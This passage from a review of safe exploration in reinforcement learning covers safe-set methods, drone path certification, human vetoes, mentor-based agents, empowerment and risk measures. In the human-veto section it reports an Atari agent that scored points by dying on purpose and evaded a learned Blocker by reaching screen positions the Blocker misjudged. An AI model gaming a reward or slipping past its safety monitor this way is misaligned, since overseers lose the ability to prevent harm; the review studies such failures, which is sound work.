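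| Lowest value possible, given measurements in the earlier certified cells | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

The first measurement is 3, so the second cell is worth at least 2, the third at least 1 and the fourth at least 0. The agent can enter all three. The fifth could still be −1, but the agent measures 2 in the third cell, so the fifth must be at least 0. The agent enters the fifth cell and measures 0, which means the sixth could be −1, so it stops. It has certified five of the eight safe cells and never enters the three beyond the ditch.

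The agent doesn't discover the ditch either. If the sixth cell were worth 0, every cell in the row would be safe, but the agent would make the same five measurements and stop in the same place. It never reaches the last part of the row because it can't tell whether the next cell is a ditch or level ground without stepping on it.

The outcome also depends heavily on the bound. If an unsure designer allowed a change of 2 per cell, the agent would have to stop after the fourth cell. Wrongly assuming a change of at most one half would be worse, because the first measurement alone would then certify the first seven cells as safe, including the ditch.

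### Safe Stochastic Explorer

Robots skid, and the objects they push don't always move as expected. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to actions with random results. A new state must pass three tests. It must be safe, the agent must be able to get back from it to the states already certified, and every state where the agent might land on the way to the new state must also pass the first two tests. In the row of cells, if the robot sometimes slid two cells instead of one, it could no longer step right from the fourth cell, because it might end up in the sixth.

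Random movement makes the return test harder too, because no fixed sequence of steps is sure to bring the agent home. The algorithm looks for states where some action has at least a small chance of moving the agent closer to home and no chance of taking it outside the certified area. It then removes any state from which random movement could take the agent to a state without such an action, and repeats this until no more states need to be removed. From any remaining state, the agent can keep trying until it gets home.

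The agent also keeps a second, optimistic set of states that might turn out to be safe, but it can't enter a state just because it is in this set. It picks the states most useful for reaching its goal, then takes measurements at certified states close enough to settle whether they are safe. Shinde and colleagues assume that a separate, unsafe exploration algorithm supplies the goals. This could be a curious algorithm, in which case a curiosity bonus would determine where the agent tries to go, and the safe set would determine whether and how it goes there.

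They compared their method with an earlier one that expands a safe set but assumes that actions have fixed results. In the first two tests in the table, a simulated ground robot had to reach a goal among hazards such as craters and quicksand. In the third, a simulated arm had to cross a tabletop by pushing objects that looked identical but differed in weight and balance. Tipping one by more than about 18 degrees counted as a violation.

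| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Violated the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Robot in continuous space | Earlier method | 42% | 50% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% |
| | The same, with gradually relaxed caution | 88% | 10% |
| Arm pushing objects | Earlier method | 36% | 51% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less randomness assumed | 82% | 4% |
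| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more randomness assumed | 76% | 0% |

The grid result is impressive because the robot moved as intended only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise drifted diagonally. The grid was also the only one of the three settings where the method included the full return test. There were no violations in 80 runs, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent, so the case for safety on the grid rests mainly on the mathematics. The mathematics assumes that the agent knows the probability of each slip, always knows where it is and starts in a region where it can stay safe indefinitely.

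In continuous space, Shinde and colleagues dropped the return test because tracking the necessary sets would take too much computation. They attribute the violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen settings in the statistical model of safety. In about 23 per cent of the runs, the robot stayed within the safety limit but didn't reach the goal. Letting it lower its required level of confidence whenever it ran out of places to measure eliminated almost all of these unfinished runs, raising the success rate by 18 percentage points and the violation rate by 3. Many owners would accept that exchange if a violation meant a dented bumper, but under the blocking view it is unacceptable where the damage is permanent.

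Shinde and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm, which had to push past Pringles cans weighted with rocks and packing foam. In both of the layouts they showed, the arm reached the goal without tipping a can too far. An arm that ignored safety and went straight for the goal knocked cans over. These results show that the method can work on hardware, but they are little evidence of how it compares with other cautious methods.

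### An informative path with a safe backup

A drone can't hover indefinitely while it certifies one small region after another. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) lets it take a longer detour to learn something, but only if it can prove in advance that the whole detour is safe. The paper criticises the usual practice of adding a weighted exploration term to the objective. If the weight is too large, exploration makes the mission too inefficient, and if it is too small, the drone learns little. The framework instead decides whether each detour is worth making.

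The drone starts with a backup path to its destination. This path is safe for every value of the unknown quantities that the drone has not ruled out. At each planning step, the drone then does the following:

1. It generates several informative paths of different lengths, each of which ends by rejoining the backup.
2. It draws a tube around each path, wide enough to contain the drone whatever the unknown quantities and the wind turn out to be, and rejects any path whose tube touches an obstacle.
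3. It rejects any path that would push the total mission cost over a set budget.
4. It flies the remaining path with the highest score. If none remains, it continues along the backup for a short time.
5. It uses the new data to narrow the range of possible values and plans a new backup.

Mission cost here means control effort and distance from the goal, not harm. Suppose the budget is 110, the drone has used 40 and the backup would use another 60. A detour that adds 8 brings the total to 108 and passes, while one that adds 15 fails. The score is the expected reduction in uncertainty, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the path gets longer, so learning early scores higher. SOOPER also falls back on a safe policy, but its safety check uses expected cost, while this one covers every possibility within the stated limits.

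Naveed and colleagues tested the framework on two simulated drones with unknown air resistance. The first had one unknown drag coefficient. A six-second detour helped to narrow its range of possible values by 88 per cent, and the mission's total cost, including the detour, was 82.5 per cent of that of a mission flown on the cautious backup alone. For the second drone, with two unknown coefficients, the figure was 81.3 per cent. Exploring lowered the total cost because, with better estimates of air resistance, the drones no longer had to plan for such bad cases.

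The second drone flew through a narrow corridor, where the safety check rejected many of the informative paths. It narrowed the range for one coefficient by 89 per cent but the range for the other by only 34 per cent. Part of the loss was avoidable, because the program generated informative paths first and checked their safety only afterwards. Naveed and colleagues plan to build safety into the search, which might find safe paths that are just as informative.

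The proof requires a lot of prior knowledge. It relies on the drone's equations of motion except for the drag coefficients, a range that certainly contains each coefficient, the drone's exact position and speed, and the greatest possible disturbance. The drone doesn't have to discover an unknown kind of danger.

### Whether the boundary can move

Defenders of blocking can argue that the boundary reflects what the agent knows and moves as that knowledge improves, in reply to the obvious complaint that the agent never learns what lies beyond it. In the water tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because up to 2 litres a second might flow in. If the designer learned that the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, at most 4.5 litres could arrive in three seconds, and the limit could rise to 94.5. The shield blocks only actions that could be unsafe according to its model,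 so making the model more precise usually means blocking less. The drones refined their model in a similar way during flight, by narrowing down their own air resistance.

A longer-range sensor also helps. Suppose the agent in the row of cells could measure the next cell without entering it. In the version where the sixth cell is worth 0, it would see that the cell is safe, step forward and go on to certify the entire row. In the original version, it would at least discover the ditch. With a range of four cells, it could stand in the fifth cell and measure every cell up to the ninth, and so learn the value of the whole row without taking an unsafe step.

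It still couldn't get to the last three cells, because the only route to them crosses the ditch. On open ground there might be a way around, and a better sensor would help find it. A robot that could step over one cell could cross directly, as long as it could also step back.

Sensors can only detect dangers that show from a distance. A rover's camera can measure a slope, but it may not be able to tell whether a crust of soil will hold the rover's weight. If the only way to find out is to drive onto the crust, the safe set can't grow in that direction until someone else has tested the ground.

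## The view that people should approve or perform risky exploration

A person may already know whether a crust of soil will hold a rover, or may at least know not to drive onto it. Some researchers therefore want people to take part in the agent's exploration. In one arrangement, a person watches every action and vetoes the dangerous ones, which works only if the person can recognise a danger in time. In another, the agent acts alone but asks for help when it is unsure, so it has to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. In a third, the agent leaves exploring to a mentor, a trusted person or policy that acts in its place. The mentor has to avoid danger but doesn't have to be able to explain how.

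### A person with a veto

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human vetoes on agents learning Atari games. A person saw each action before it reached the game and, if it looked catastrophic, blocked it, sent a safe action instead and penalized the agent. A catastrophe was anything the person considered unacceptable even from a beginner. For a car learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian would count, but driving too slowly wouldn't.

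Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so the person's decisions also became training data. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker had learned to imitate those decisions and took over from the person. The Blocker is a kind of shield, but it learns from examples instead of following a written rule, so there is no proof that it works.

Dying in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose some outcomes to treat as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, oversight only reduced the death rate, from one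 every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

The researchers also trained agents with penalties for catastrophes but without blocking, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, the likely reason was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently.

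An early version of the *Road Runner* Blocker failed after 16 million frames of training. An agent can earn more points in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote. The Blocker presumably misjudged this position because it looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent's exploration as a random search for images that the Blocker misjudges. A novelty bonus would probably speed up this search, because it rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar images, where a network trained on familiar ones is least reliable.

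### The cost of attention

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In *Pong*, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. The ratio was this low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, someone would have had to watch it for 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples.

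If walking off a ledge in *Montezuma's Revenge* counts as a catastrophe, a person would have to watch the agent for an estimated minimum of one year. The agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges, and the person couldn't stop watching before then.

By this formula, a careful agent needs more supervision than a reckless one, so curiosity could be useful early in training. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that begin by exploring systematically and aggressively, and cite work on a count-based novelty bonus. Such an agent would attempt many catastrophic actions while the person was still watching. Each attempt the person blocked would do no harm and would become a training example.

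Human oversight gets harder as the agent improves. At 0.8 seconds per observation, a person watching the untrained *Pong* agent sees an attempted catastrophe about every two minutes, compared with every 22 hours on average for the trained agent. A person who approved everything the trained agent did would be right 99.999 per cent of the time, so approving without looking could easily become a habit.

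Even motivated people make mistakes. The overseers in these experiments were two of the researchers, and they slowed the games down to give themselves time. After the *Road Runner* failure, they spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. That is a large effect for a few labelling errors, but we can't infer from it how carefully people would review an agent's actions as a daily job.

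A veto also has to come in time. The experiments used only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. Losing a point in *Pong* is different, because the mistake that decides the point may come hundreds of frames earlier, and the overseer would need to be good at the game to spot it. Some real tasks move too fast for a person to step in.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that systems that train robots with human help still generally rely on an operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and work out the correction. In the paper's system, a second learning agent does the last two jobs, and a human can take over as a backstop. This should reduce the burden on the operator, but the second agent could make the same kind of mistake as the Blocker, and the operator would then have to notice it after a long period in which nothing went wrong.

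### How many questions an agent must ask

If the agent can tell when it needs help, a person doesn't have to watch it all the time. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the overseer of a *Montezuma's Revenge* agent could rest while the agent stays in rooms it has already visited, and come back when it is about to enter a new one. This raises the questions of how often the agent has to ask for help and what it has to know to ask at the right moments.

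Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that sees a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The agent never learns how dangerous its own actions were. They first prove that if the share of steps on which it asks shrinks to zero, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

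Small risks are enough to cause this. Suppose an agent will face a million situations, 100 of each of 10,000 kinds. For each kind, one of two actions is safe and the other has a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal each time. The mentor knows which is which, but the agent may ask only 1,000 questions, so it has to guess for at least 9,000 kinds. If it guesses wrong for half of these, it would take the dangerous action 450,000 times, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

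The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour has a pattern it can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, where mistakes aren't fatal. They also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If s is the present situation, s′ is an earlier one and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, then

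|μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖

With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, following the earlier advice adds at most one percentage point to the risk. This agent doesn't need a value for L, whereas SafeMDP, the algorithm that certified one neighbouring state at a time, relied on a similar bound and needed its designer to supply L.

The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts on its prediction. It also occasionally asks at random, which keeps wrong predictions rare, while the similarity check limits the harm each one can do. As the number of steps grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero, and so does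 the share of steps on which it asks.

Distance from earlier situations is a measure of novelty. A novelty bonus would send the agent towards distant situations, whereas here the agent asks a mentor for help when it reaches one. An agent could use the bonus to choose where to go and the distance to decide when to ask the mentor, but it would then ask far more often.

### Learning without resets

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in a world with traps, no resets and no limit on the number of states. The paper measures regret by comparing the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and then chooses their own actions, so if the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, every later step adds to its regret.

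They prove that the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both go to zero. The speed depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over T steps, both the total regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The table shows the share of steps with a question that this implies over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

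| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 1 per cent only after 10⁴⁴ steps. These figures come from upper bounds, so a real agent might ask much less often. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are weak in high dimensions and expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would improve them considerably. They also say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

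A more serious difficulty is that the agent has to measure distances between inputs perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when it is somewhere unfamiliar. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, an agent that compares only their sizes will treat the 3.1-millimetre spot as familiar when it should ask for help. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably remains an open problem, and the failed *Road Runner* Blocker shows what can happen without it.

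### Delegating a step

In Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can delegate a single step to a mentor, who acts in its place while it watches. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and how the mentor behaves in it, and drops any that become too improbable. It draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates if not.

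This helps with the two doors from earlier, one leading to reward and the other to a trap. The agent can't choose either door, because it has one hypothesis under which the mentor never goes left and another under which the mentor never goes right. It delegates, and the mentor goes through the right-hand door. That rules out the second hypothesis, which the agent could never have done safely by itself.

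Kosoy assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the mentor never makes a move that destroys long-term value, and that in every state the mentor has at least a small probability ε of making the best long-term move. Let H be roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. Total regret relative to the best possible policy then grows at most as H^(3/4), and with high probability the number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4). If H becomes 10,000 times larger, the bound on delegations rises tenfold and the bound on average loss per step falls to a tenth.

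The bound on regret grows at least as fast as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses on the list. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, and H would have to be 10¹² to cancel it. A longer and more realistic list would also take far more computation.

### Mentee: leaving the exploring to the mentor

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues designed in response to their theorem, never explores for itself. It has beliefs about its environment, which may be any computable one, and about the mentor's policy. At each step it either does what it expects to bring the most reward or defers to the mentor. The probability of deferring depends on how much it expects to learn:

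β = Σₘ Σₖ [1/(m²(m+1))] · min{1, (η/m)·V(m, k)}

V(m, k) is the information gain that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from following the mentor for m steps, where k runs from 0 to m − 1. The constant η sets how readily Mentee defers to the mentor. Inq, the curious agent from the same line of work, uses a similar rule but explores without a mentor.

For one-step deferrals, the factor 1/(m²(m+1)) is 1/2. If η = 0.1 and Mentee expects to gain 2 bits by watching the mentor for one step, this part of the sum is 1/2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, a 10 per cent chance of deferring for one step. When the expected gain drops to 0.02 bits, the chance drops to 0.1 per cent.

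Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor. As with Inq, the amount to learn is finite, so exploration fades and predictions become accurate. Mentee's predictions are about what would happen if it followed the mentor, so it would change its own policy if that policy were still doing worse. But the proof doesn't limit the total number of deferrals, so the mentor may have to remain available indefinitely.

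They tested Mentee in the 10-by-10 grid of traps described earlier. The mentor was a program that had the locations of the traps and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor or any of the three agents that explored alone. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

The agents exploring alone had to enter an unknown cell to find out what was in it, so they kept entering new cells until they hit a trap. Mentee learned about cells by letting the mentor lead it through them, and none of those cells was a trap. When Mentee chose its own actions, it pursued reward, and unknown cells did not seem worth the risk. It beat the mentor because it could return to a reward dispenser it had seen, whereas the mentor wandered past.

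In an eight-hour shift, 6.7 per cent would be about 32 minutes of a person's time. But whether Mentee defers at each step is random, so those minutes would be scattered throughout the day, and the person could do little else that needed concentration.

### Dangers the mentor doesn't recognise

A veto stops only the dangers that the person recognises. Cohen and colleagues think a veto is the better arrangement where people can recognise the dangers, because it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well, but they doubt that people always can. In a complex environment, a mentor may never carry out some very dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger if someone else proposes it. For example, a cook who has never owned a certain cleaning product will never mix it with bleach, but might agree if a household robot asked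 to do so.

The best reason for having the mentor perform the exploration instead of approving it is that the mentor's habits can contain knowledge about safety that the mentor couldn't put into words. But the protection lasts only while the mentor is acting. Cohen and colleagues admit that only Mentee's exploration is guaranteed to be safe. When Mentee acts on what it has learned, it may generalise badly and destroy itself.

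The guarantee about Mentee's performance doesn't rule this out either. Like asymptotic optimality, it measures performance only from Mentee's current position, so Mentee can fall into a trap without violating it. The results of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues are stronger because they compare the agent with a policy that might have avoided the trap. The grid experiment was also a mild test of this danger, because Mentee knew from the start that unknown cells often held traps. An agent that didn't know about traps might have walked into one while taking a shortcut to a dispenser.

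All these methods depend on the mentor being safe. Kosoy's agent treats any action the mentor might take as safe, so if the mentor has one careless habit, the agent may adopt it. The 2024 guarantee from Plaut and colleagues is relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent that follows a reckless mentor can satisfy the guarantee and still come to harm. They suggest that if nobody can do a high-stakes task with almost no risk, it may be better not to use an agent for it.

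### Whether the mentor limits what the agent learns

The agents designed by Plaut and colleagues learn only what the mentor would do and don't use rewards to improve on it. The guarantees therefore cover performance close to the mentor's but give no reason to expect anything better.

Mentee can do better than its mentor, as it did in the grid, because it remembers what the mentor showed it and chooses the most rewarding parts. Kosoy's agent can go further. If a task takes 20 steps and the mentor makes the best move at each with probability 0.1, the mentor would complete the whole sequence correctly once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. The agent can learn the best move at each step and combine those moves, so it may master a task it has never seen the mentor complete.

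Both agents still depend on which moves the mentor makes. If the mentor never makes a certain move, Kosoy's agent can't tell whether the move is fatal or the mentor never thought of it, so it avoids the move. Mentee might try the move if it expects a high reward, but then it has no protection. An agent therefore can't make a discovery that would surprise every available mentor unless it gives up the guarantee that made its exploration safe.

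The veto leaves more room for discovery, since the agent may do anything the person doesn't object to, but it can still rule out useful strategies. In *Space Invaders*, a player can shoot a narrow slit through the barriers and attack from behind it, but the veto blocked all shots at the barriers. This didn't lower the agent's score, probably because agents of this kind didn't seem to use the trick. In a harder task, the veto might block a move that the agent needs, and the person would never learn that the move was useful.

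Cohen and colleagues end their paper with a comparison to parenting, which suggests another role for the mentor. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings free of traps, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, while the child is supposed to learn to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. A mentor could similarly choose where an agent explores and let it choose its own actions, so that it could discover things the mentor had never tried. But after learning in a world made safe for it, the agent would have to recognise dangers it had never been allowed to encounter.

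## The view that the drive itself should be changed

Budgets, shields and mentors all leave the exploration bonus unchanged. The agent still earns more at the ledge than in the room, so something else has to keep it away. Some researchers think the problem is what the bonus rewards. They argue that an agent should be rewarded for learning only where it keeps control over what happens next. It would then have little reason to go to the ledge.

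Part of the argument is about usefulness rather than harm. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that seeking novelty and information gain isn't enough to give an agent an understanding it can act on, and that the agent also needs to learn which outcomes it can bring about.

### Empowerment as a counterweight

The usual measure of control is empowerment:

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

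A is the agent's action, S′ is the next state, and I is their mutual information, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its actions.

Suppose a robot can step left or right. On firm ground, its choice determines where it ends up, so its empowerment is 1 bit. On ice where it is equally likely to slide left or right whatever it chooses, its empowerment is 0. If it goes the wrong way one time in ten, its empowerment is about 0.53 bits. Empowerment therefore falls as aleatoric uncertainty rises, and an agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to watch a noisy television.

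The measure does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. If a robot is on firm ground beside a pool of lava, being able to step in reliably adds to its one-step empowerment, as one more thing it can do. The robot avoids the lava only because it would have no control afterwards. Being able to push someone down the stairs would also count as control, and the robot would lose none by doing it.

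### Lava and ice

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu compared empowerment with curiosity in a small grid. The agent starts in the upper right corner and must leave through a gap between walls and lava. Lava ends the episode. The agent can then reach a larger area at the bottom right by a short cut across slippery ice or a longer route over firm floor. It can move forward, turn left or turn right, and it gets no external reward.

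The researchers gave the agent one of five drives: novelty, information gain, empowerment, or the sum or product of the last two. They ran a simple version, which counted how often each action led to each state, for five rounds of 10,000 steps each.

The agent driven by information gain alone discovered the most, but it died often. It kept returning to the ice to learn exactly how it slipped, and some slips ended in lava. Each death sent it back to a familiar corner. Returning to a familiar place deterred the curious agents in *Breakout*, but it didn't deter this one. The agent driven by empowerment alone never died and never left its starting position. The agent driven by the sum of information gain and empowerment had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. It explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it recognised that it couldn't control its movements there.

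The formulas help explain all three results. After a single trial, the agent's model gives about 99 per cent probability to the outcome the agent saw. This is correct on firm floor, where little remains to learn, but on ice the next outcome may differ, so the information gain stays high for longer. In theory the gain still fades, but an agent can die many times before it does.

Empowerment keeps the agent in its corner because the agent has to estimate empowerment from the same model. For a cell the agent has never entered, the model predicts the same outcome for every action, so the estimated empowerment is 0 and the cell looks as uncontrollable as ice. Even in a firm cell the agent knows well, its empowerment is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because it has three actions. That is no more than it could get in its corner, so it has nothing to gain by leaving.

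When information gain and empowerment are added together, the information gain term rewards the agent for entering the unknown cell. Once the agent knows what its actions do there, that reward is gone, and the empowerment reward remains only if the cell is firm.

The weak point is how the agent recognises ice. After one trial without a slip, ice looks almost as reliable as floor, so the agent learns the difference by slipping. If the ice borders lava, the first slip may be fatal, and a real robot cannot start a new episode afterwards. The ratio of discoveries to deaths does not reflect this, because an agent that finds 200 states and dies four times scores the same as one that finds 50 and dies once.

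### The same drives with a learned model

Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of the world from images, and counted discoveries and deaths over a million steps. With empowerment alone, the agent now explored the whole starting room but still didn't get past the gap. Combining the drives helped again, though less clearly.

They then tested the dangers separately in four simpler grids, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. The agent first explored with one of the drives and no external reward, and then had to earn external reward in a new layout. Novelty and information gain prepared it better for predictable grids, and empowerment prepared it better for random ones. The combinations of drives generally did at least as well as any single drive.

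In the random, harmless grid, the agent with information gain rarely reached the goal during its first phase, because it kept watching walls that moved at random. Information gain as textbooks define it shouldn't reward this, but the Dreamer agent can't compute that quantity. It instead uses the gap between what its model predicted and what it inferred after seeing the next image. That gap probably stays large when the next image is random, as the prediction error did for the agents stuck at the noisy television.

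The agent driven by novelty alone had a different problem. Its learned description of the world kept changing slightly, so it could find novelty while staying in place.

Changing the drive therefore also requires a way to compute the new one. The sum worked best when the researchers had told the agent exactly what counts as a state.

### What a drive for control leaves unlearned

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, points out that an agent seeking empowerment could stay in a fairly small area with many states to switch between. The agent that never left its corner is an extreme case of this.

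The machine with the alarm, described earlier, shows that seeking control can also permanently keep an agent from learning something. In play mode, the agent can choose which digits the display may show, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment at every other step. Inspection mode, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, gives it none. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest empowerment skips the inspection. They also prove that total undiscounted information gain is never higher under a less informative policy when the number of possible worlds is finite. Adding empowerment to such a drive removes that guarantee.

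Experiments without danger support the same conclusion. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six drives in many randomly generated environments. With few exceptions, information gain was best for finding every state and for learning an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. The paper recommends combining novelty with information gain, without empowerment. But none of its three measures counts harm, and avoiding harm is the reason for wanting empowerment.

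People seem to seek both variety and control when they explore. In 2025, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* compared adults and children with artificial agents in a video game, and found that players who explored more successfully also had higher empowerment and saw a wider variety of states. Information gain may have been a poorer guide because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. The results suggest that variety may matter most early on, and control later, when players have visited most states but can't yet influence them reliably. These are correlations, so they don't show that seeking control made anyone a better explorer.

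### Looking at the worst outcomes

Another way to change the drive is to judge plans by their worst outcomes instead of their average result. Conditional value at risk at the 10 per cent level, for example, is the average of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. An agent that maximises it chooses between plans only by how bad those outcomes are.

Suppose a robot must make ten trips. The known route gives a reward of 8 per trip. A new route gives 10 on a good trip and −10 on a bad one, and the chance of trouble is 5 per cent. The result depends on the kind of trouble.

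| Plan | Average total | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Take the known route every time | 80 | 80 |
| Try the new route, which may always be bad, and go back to the known one if it is | 98.1 | 81 |
| Try the new route once, with trouble striking at random on any trip | 81 | 72 |
| Take the new route, which may destroy the robot on the first trip | 94.5 | 45 |

In the second row, for example, the worst tenth is made up of the 5 per cent of cases where the route is bad, each with a total of −10 + 9 × 8 = 62, and another 5 per cent where it is good, each with a total of 100. Their average is 81.

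All three gambles beat the known route on average, but only one still does when judged by its worst tenth of outcomes. In that gamble, the robot learns something useful and can recover if it was wrong. This is close to what one would want from a safe explorer, and it needs no exploration bonus because the total already includes the value of the information.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the measure to an agent that keeps and updates probabilities over possible environments. Because the measure is applied to the total return, it covers both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Biologists use similar models for animals, since something new may be food or a predator. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen et al., 2025) uses one to explain why some mice approach new things much more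 cautiously than others. Mice may differ in the rewards and threats they expect, or in how averse they are to risk.

The measure reduces the risk an agent accepts but doesn't remove it. In the last row of the table, a robot that maximises the average over all outcomes would take the new route if the chance of destruction were below about 18 per cent, while one that maximises the average over the worst tenth would take it only below about 1.8 per cent. The second robot also has to know that chance, because if it gives no weight to the possibility of destruction, the worst tenth of outcomes will look fine to it.

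### Separating the two uncertainties

Another option is to keep the bonus but attach it to only one kind of uncertainty. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) reward an agent for epistemic uncertainty and penalise it for aleatoric uncertainty.

Their agent trains five neural networks to predict what follows each action. Each network gives a forecast and also an estimate of how noisy the result will be. The average of the noise estimates measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the networks measures epistemic uncertainty. At every step the agent simulates many possible action sequences, finds a cheap one, carries out its first action and plans again. The cost of a sequence is

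task cost − w₁·(epistemic) + w₂·(aleatoric) + w₃·(steps with too high a chance of violation)

where the w's are weights. The last term counts the steps at which the predicted chance of entering a forbidden region exceeds a limit δ, whichever kind of uncertainty causes it.

One test was a maze with three bridges over lava. The longest had walls, a shorter one had none, and the shortest was exposed to sudden gusts of wind. An agent that considered only expected cost found the unwalled bridge and never explored further. With the epistemic bonus, the agent explored much more of the maze, and it didn't get stuck at the windy bridge, because the uncertainty from the wind is aleatoric.

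The researchers then tested how well an agent using this learned model could reach the goal. Without the aleatoric penalty, it sometimes tried the windy bridge, and it succeeded in 58 per cent of 50 runs. With the penalty, it succeeded in up to 96 per cent, but too large a penalty made it so cautious that it moved very slowly. In another simulated task, a robot arm learned to slide a box across the table and lift it only where its grip was steady.

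These are good results for an agent that has finished exploring. The success rates leave out whatever happened while the agent was collecting data on all three bridges, so they provide little evidence about safe exploration.

The separation also fails against a simple kind of danger. A rotten plank that breaks under every robot isn't random at all, so its aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Before anyone has stepped on it, its epistemic uncertainty is high. Suppose both weights are 1 and the agent compares three ways across a gap, using made-up figures:

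| Crossing | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy bridge, well known | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Walled bridge, partly explored | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rotten plank, never tried | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent avoids the wind and goes straight to the plank. Moldovan and Abbeel's correction would have had the opposite effect because it lowers the estimated chance of return where the agent knows least.

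Only the last term of the cost can stop the agent here. If the networks disagree about the plank, some of the outcomes they predict will probably include a fall, which raises the estimated chance of a violation. But that term is a constraint, so a designer must specify the forbidden region, and the networks must be uncertain about the right things. Vlastelica and colleagues themselves warn that an agent may enter unsafe regions where it underestimates the uncertainty. The new drive therefore handles random dangers, but unknown dangers still require the kind of constraint it was supposed to make less necessary.

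### A robot hand that learned to be gentle

Some harms come in degrees, and there the idea has worked better. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot hand with touch sensors to handle objects without hitting them hard. They defined impact m as the increase in force from one step to the next, and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

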